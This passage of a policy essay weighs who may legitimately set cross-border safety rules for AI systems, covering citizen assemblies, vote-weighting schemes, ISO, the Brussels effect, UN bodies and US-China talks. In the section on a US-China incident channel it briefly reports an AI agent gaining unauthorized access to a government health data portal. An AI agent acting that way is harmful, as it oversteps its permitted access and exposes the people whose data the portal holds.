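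Organized interests could also capture the process. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the Council's training materials, and the companies would write some of the constitutions. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, a constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, but only if people with good intentions held 75% of the seats on the deliberating committee. That condition excludes much of the danger, because lobbyists would concentrate on the committee. Recording dissent is a more convincing safeguard, because outsiders could see if the same village always ended up in the minority text and ask why.

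Developers can defend their veto on the grounds that they are responsible for the product and know about misuse that participants never see. This is a good reason to let them delay a rule they consider dangerous, but not to let them reject one privately, especially a stricter rule that would cost them sales. Developers could instead be required to publish their objections and evidence, and a public agency could then decide. Frazier's plan would keep the veto but make it expensive to use, though perhaps not expensive enough to deter a company that earned only 2% of its revenue from the federal government.

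## Evidence from rules that cross borders

A company that earns only 2% of its revenue from the US government can ignore an American council partly because most of its customers live elsewhere. Those customers get the same rules but can't serve on the council. The grid controller would raise the same problem if its maker sold one verified version to operators in dozens of countries. Each legislature could authorize the cap on deaths for its own residents, but none represents the residents of all those countries.

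### What could make a shared rule legitimate

International law traditionally relies on state consent, so a rule binds the states that agreed to it. The strongest objection, from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), is that many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on to the rules they accept. Defenders can reply that requiring every state's consent at least protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that the requirement would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them.

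Counting only the consent of democratic states helps, but that consent may not be voluntary. A poor democracy can stay out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) only at great economic cost. A country would be in a similar position if it could refuse the controller only by keeping a deadlier grid. Democratic governments also answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners their decisions affect.

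Cosmopolitan democracy would give everyone in the world an equal say. Buchanan and Keohane object that the conditions for it don't exist, because there is no worldwide political community that regularly debates common problems, and a federation of existing states would include many undemocratic ones. Their objection is a strong reason not to wait for a world vote before restraining a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that such a vote would lack legitimacy if people could hold one.

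Their own standard lies between these views. An institution should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, and it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better. It also needs integrity, meaning that its actions match its stated goals and procedures. The UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions, fell short on integrity. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN bodies did not follow their own rules on accountability.

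The more of these criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but there is a strong presumption against it without the ongoing consent of rights-respecting democracies. Accountability requires standards, information and someone able to penalize the institution when it falls short. But the World Bank was highly accountable to its largest donors, which did little for the people its rules affected. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to justify their main policies in public and to let outsiders challenge whom they answer to. If an institution persistently withholds the information critics need, people should presume that it is illegitimate.

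A developer that sold the same controller everywhere might reduce deaths, respect basic rights and keep its promises. It would still fail this standard if it answered only to its shareholders or kept its test data secret.

The standard's main weakness is that it gives many affected people information but little power. A villager in a country without elections could read the developer's justification and show that it was wrong, but the developer might not change anything. Two institutions could also pass every test and propose different caps, so the standard can rule out a bad rule-maker but can't settle how many deaths a specification should allow.

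### Three ways to count the same countries

If countries vote on the number, someone must decide how much each vote counts. Suppose three countries share a controller and have 1.4 billion, 340 million and 5 million people, roughly the populations of China, the US and New Zealand. The largest wants a loose cap on deaths and the other two want a strict one. A cap needs two-thirds of the votes to pass, and the existing rule stays if neither does.

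| How votes are counted | 1,400 million people | 340 million people | 5 million people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally per person | 80.2% | 19.5% | 0.3% | The loose cap passes |
| Equally per state | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | The strict cap passes |
| By the square root of population | 64.4% | 31.7% | 3.8% | Neither passes |

The argument for giving each person an equal vote is that everyone's life and judgment matter equally, wherever they live. But in this example, that lets one country decide for all three. Giving each state an equal vote protects the claim of a small self-governing people not to live under a larger neighbor's rules, though it also gives each person in the smallest country as much weight as 280 people in the largest.

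Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, made the argument for square roots in 1946. Suppose each country holds its own vote and sends a delegate who follows the majority. If n people vote independently, as if by tossing coins, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is about √(2/(πn)). That is roughly 1 in 2,800 in the smallest country and 1 in 47,000 in the largest. A voter in the largest country is about 17 times less likely to decide the result, so her delegate should have about 17 times as much influence, which is the ratio of the square roots of the two populations.

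However, people don't vote independently and at random, which Penrose's argument assumes. If most people in a country share the same interests and news, one vote is less likely to break a tie than he assumed, and weights closer to population may be fairer. His argument also fails for a country without free elections, because its citizens have no influence over the delegate. A country's share of the votes is also not the same as its influence. With 64.4% of the votes, the largest country would decide everything if a simple majority were enough.

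Countries can also combine schemes. Most decisions in the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, need support from 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. In the example, this rule would block both caps, because too few states support the loose cap and the states that support the strict cap have too few people.

None of these schemes accounts for how much each country has at stake. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that Christiano's theory implies that law made by equal votes is illegitimate when stakes are unequal. Christiano prefers a system based on agreements between states, and Lefkowitz thinks its real advantage here is that each state can decide whether to join. That works for a trade agreement, but a country can't opt out of the effects of a pandemic that begins in a neighboring country.

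Each country could work out the table and support whichever voting scheme favored it. Countries could limit this by agreeing on the scheme for each kind of harm before anyone proposes a cap. Votes per person suit a danger that threatens people everywhere, while votes per state are easier to justify when a rule affects how each country runs its own institutions.

### Who writes the rules now

Countries already vote on technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, about 170 in all, and writes AI standards in a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission. Roughly 40 countries participate in the committee and can vote. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

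Each country has one vote at ISO, but to use that vote well, it has to find experts and pay for their time. Most of ISO's members are developing countries, while many of the experts who draft standards work for large companies that can afford to send them, as is also the case on the European committee on AI standards.

Equal votes do not produce equal influence even among rich countries. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies for *The New Global Rulers* (2011) and found that European companies tended to shape international standards more successfully than American ones. They attributed this to Europe's better-coordinated national standards bodies, which gave companies earlier information and a clearer common position.

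ISO standards are voluntary, but WTO rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A country that sent nobody to the drafting meetings may therefore end up with the standard in its own law.

EU rules also spread to other countries without a vote there. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company may follow the EU's stricter rule everywhere if the EU market is too large to give up and separate versions of a product would cost too much. The EU required new phones to have a standard charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple adopted that port for its new iPhones worldwide in 2023.

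About 450 million people live in the EU, or 5.5% of the world's population, and only its citizens can vote for its parliament. People elsewhere often benefit from EU protections that their own governments would not have provided. But EU legislators have little reason to consider other countries where a strict rule makes a useful machine unaffordable.

The effect is weaker when companies can easily separate their markets. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU, citing the EU's competition rules, but released them elsewhere. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI Act would spread to other countries. It is too early to judge this prediction because the act's main duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. A verified controller might be harder to adapt for different markets than a phone, because each version could need its own proof.

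AI developers can set cross-border rules without any agreement between states. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude apply in nearly every country where the companies offer their models. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. In a trial, it consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly one for every 800,000 of those users. Defenders can say that users are free to choose another chatbot, including Chinese ones built under different rules, but this defence doesn't extend to residents whose grid runs on an imported controller, because they can't choose a different one.

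### An equal seat at the UN

In 2026, the UN tried to include more countries in AI governance through two new bodies. Its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on July 1, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. In its announcement, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026), the UN said that the countries most exposed to AI's effects had been given the least say in its governance. It claimed that the Dialogue corrected this by giving every government an equal seat.

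Governments had equal seats in the Dialogue, but it can't make binding rules. Its co-chair Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, said in an interview carried by allAfrica that the leading developers were concentrated in two countries. Other governments could state their concerns in Geneva, but they had no vote on what those developers released.

The consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Respondents chose to take part, so the submissions don't represent the world's population. They still suggest that a vote among governments could produce different priorities from a vote that included everyone else.

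The panel has the narrower task of assessing the evidence. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The panel could help countries argue about acceptable risk without also arguing about the facts. But Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments need evidence to make good rules and may miss their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. Better science won't remove this difficulty, because how long to wait is a value choice that the panel's expertise does not entitle it to make for everyone.

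### Citizens alongside governments

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation, where one of ARIA's funded teams works. It launched a white paper in July, published recommendations for the next Dialogue on July 31, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The campaign is still asking for a formal place in the UN process.

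Local assemblies could tell officials what a general survey would miss, such as which buildings a neighborhood most needs to keep supplied with power. Somebody would still have to combine their conclusions into one position for the world. If each assembly counted equally, places with more organizers would have more influence.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global citizens' assembly in September 2026. They compare the race to build advanced AI to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone gains most by cooperating but fears that someone else will leave. Suppose a country gets 4 points if both it and its rival slow down, 3 if it races whatever the rival does, and 0 if it slows down alone. It should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same.

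On this view, countries need reassurance more than punishment. Landemore and Tang call for verification and a witness that all parties trust. They argue that evaluators hired by AI companies, who judge the companies against the companies' own thresholds, can't reassure a rival government. An assembly independent of both companies and governments would have a better claim to be impartial.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If a government would get 5 points for racing while its rival slowed down, it would race even if it completely trusted the rival, so reassurance would not be enough. Governments probably disagree internally about which payoffs they face, so an assembly might help those who favor restraint even if it didn't change everyone's mind.

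Choosing members by a worldwide lottery would give each person an equal chance. An assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from a country of 1.4 billion, but a country of 5 million would have only a 6% chance of having any. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to speak freely, or might have been chosen because officials interfered with the draw. Organizers could reserve seats for small countries and protect members' identities, but this would make the lottery somewhat less equal and the assembly less open.

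Landemore argues on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026) that elected officials, experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide AI's purpose and limits. That is a good argument for consulting a global assembly. Giving the assembly the final word would require a stronger argument, because the people affected could not dismiss its members, just as voters could not dismiss Frazier's Council. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 randomly selected people to write a declaration on climate change, but no government had to follow it.

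### The two countries that could act

The US and China could restrain most leading developers without waiting for a global body. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US and China also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. On November 10, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

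A warning channel needs a threshold for which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. That agreement would be a small, two-party safety specification. The same article mentions that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, but Australia would have no right to a warning through a US-China channel.

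After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent reported an agreement on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a machine choosing where to send a supply truck, while the second might not cover a single drone strike. A verifier could not check either version until somebody defined the terms.

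VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. China's account promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", but didn't say what they would be or when they would be set (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He had told the summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

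By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the strongest argument for these talks is comparative benefit, since no other pair of governments could do as much to slow a dangerous race. The talks do badly on accountability, because about four-fifths of the world's people live outside the two countries and cannot examine unpublished agreements. China's government also has no democratic authorization to consent. An unwritten understanding that prevents a war may still be worth having, but it is a weak basis for rules that other countries must follow.

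### Which harms cannot be left to local choice

A single worldwide specification would be easier to verify and would stop countries from using looser limits to attract operators. But it would repeat any mistake everywhere, and some countries would suffer from a limit that suited others. Suppose a cap of four deaths a year requires backup equipment that a poor region can't afford. A cheaper controller would reduce deaths on the region's old grid from 12 a year to seven, but the cap would forbid it, so the region would have to keep the old grid.

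A shared minimum with local variation would let the region choose the cheaper controller. This is reasonable where the people who bear the risk also benefit from the system and can change the rule. Countries also differ in their preferences about risk, as the Moral Machine's clusters suggest, and different limits would let each country learn from the others' results. But if a dictator chooses a loose cap, the residents haven't chosen it, and even a fair local vote can't authorize harm to people across the border.

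Power failures can spread across borders. In September 2003 a tree touched a power line in Switzerland and set off a chain of failures that left nearly all of Italy without power. A region with an isolated grid could set its own cap on deaths, but one connected to its neighbors should have to meet shared limits on failures that could spread. The same reasoning applies to screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and to preventing AI agents from breaking into foreign computers, because the loosest country's limit partly determines the risk for everyone.

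The risks allowed by separate national caps can also add up. If 190 countries each allow a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing the same worldwide catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1 in 526. Countries would therefore need a worldwide limit and a way to divide it, which raises the dispute over weighting again. If the total were 1 in 100,000, equal shares would allow each country about 1 in 19 million. Shares by population would allow a country of 5 million people about 1 in 164 million, and one of 1,400 million about 1 in 590,000.

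The minimum should also protect people from their own governments. No local majority should be able to authorize a controller that cuts off a village because of its religion, or a car that selects victims by their sex. Buchanan and Keohane's list of basic rights is a good starting point because countries would need to agree on little to accept it. A longer list might formally protect more people, but fewer countries might consent to it.

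States could put these limits in a treaty, publish the reasons for each number and let affected outsiders challenge them. The US and China would have to take part for limits on the most advanced systems to work, but they should not write the limits alone. They could begin by opening their incident channel to any country an AI system has harmed. Australia could then learn of a breach without the US or China having to share the technology behind it.
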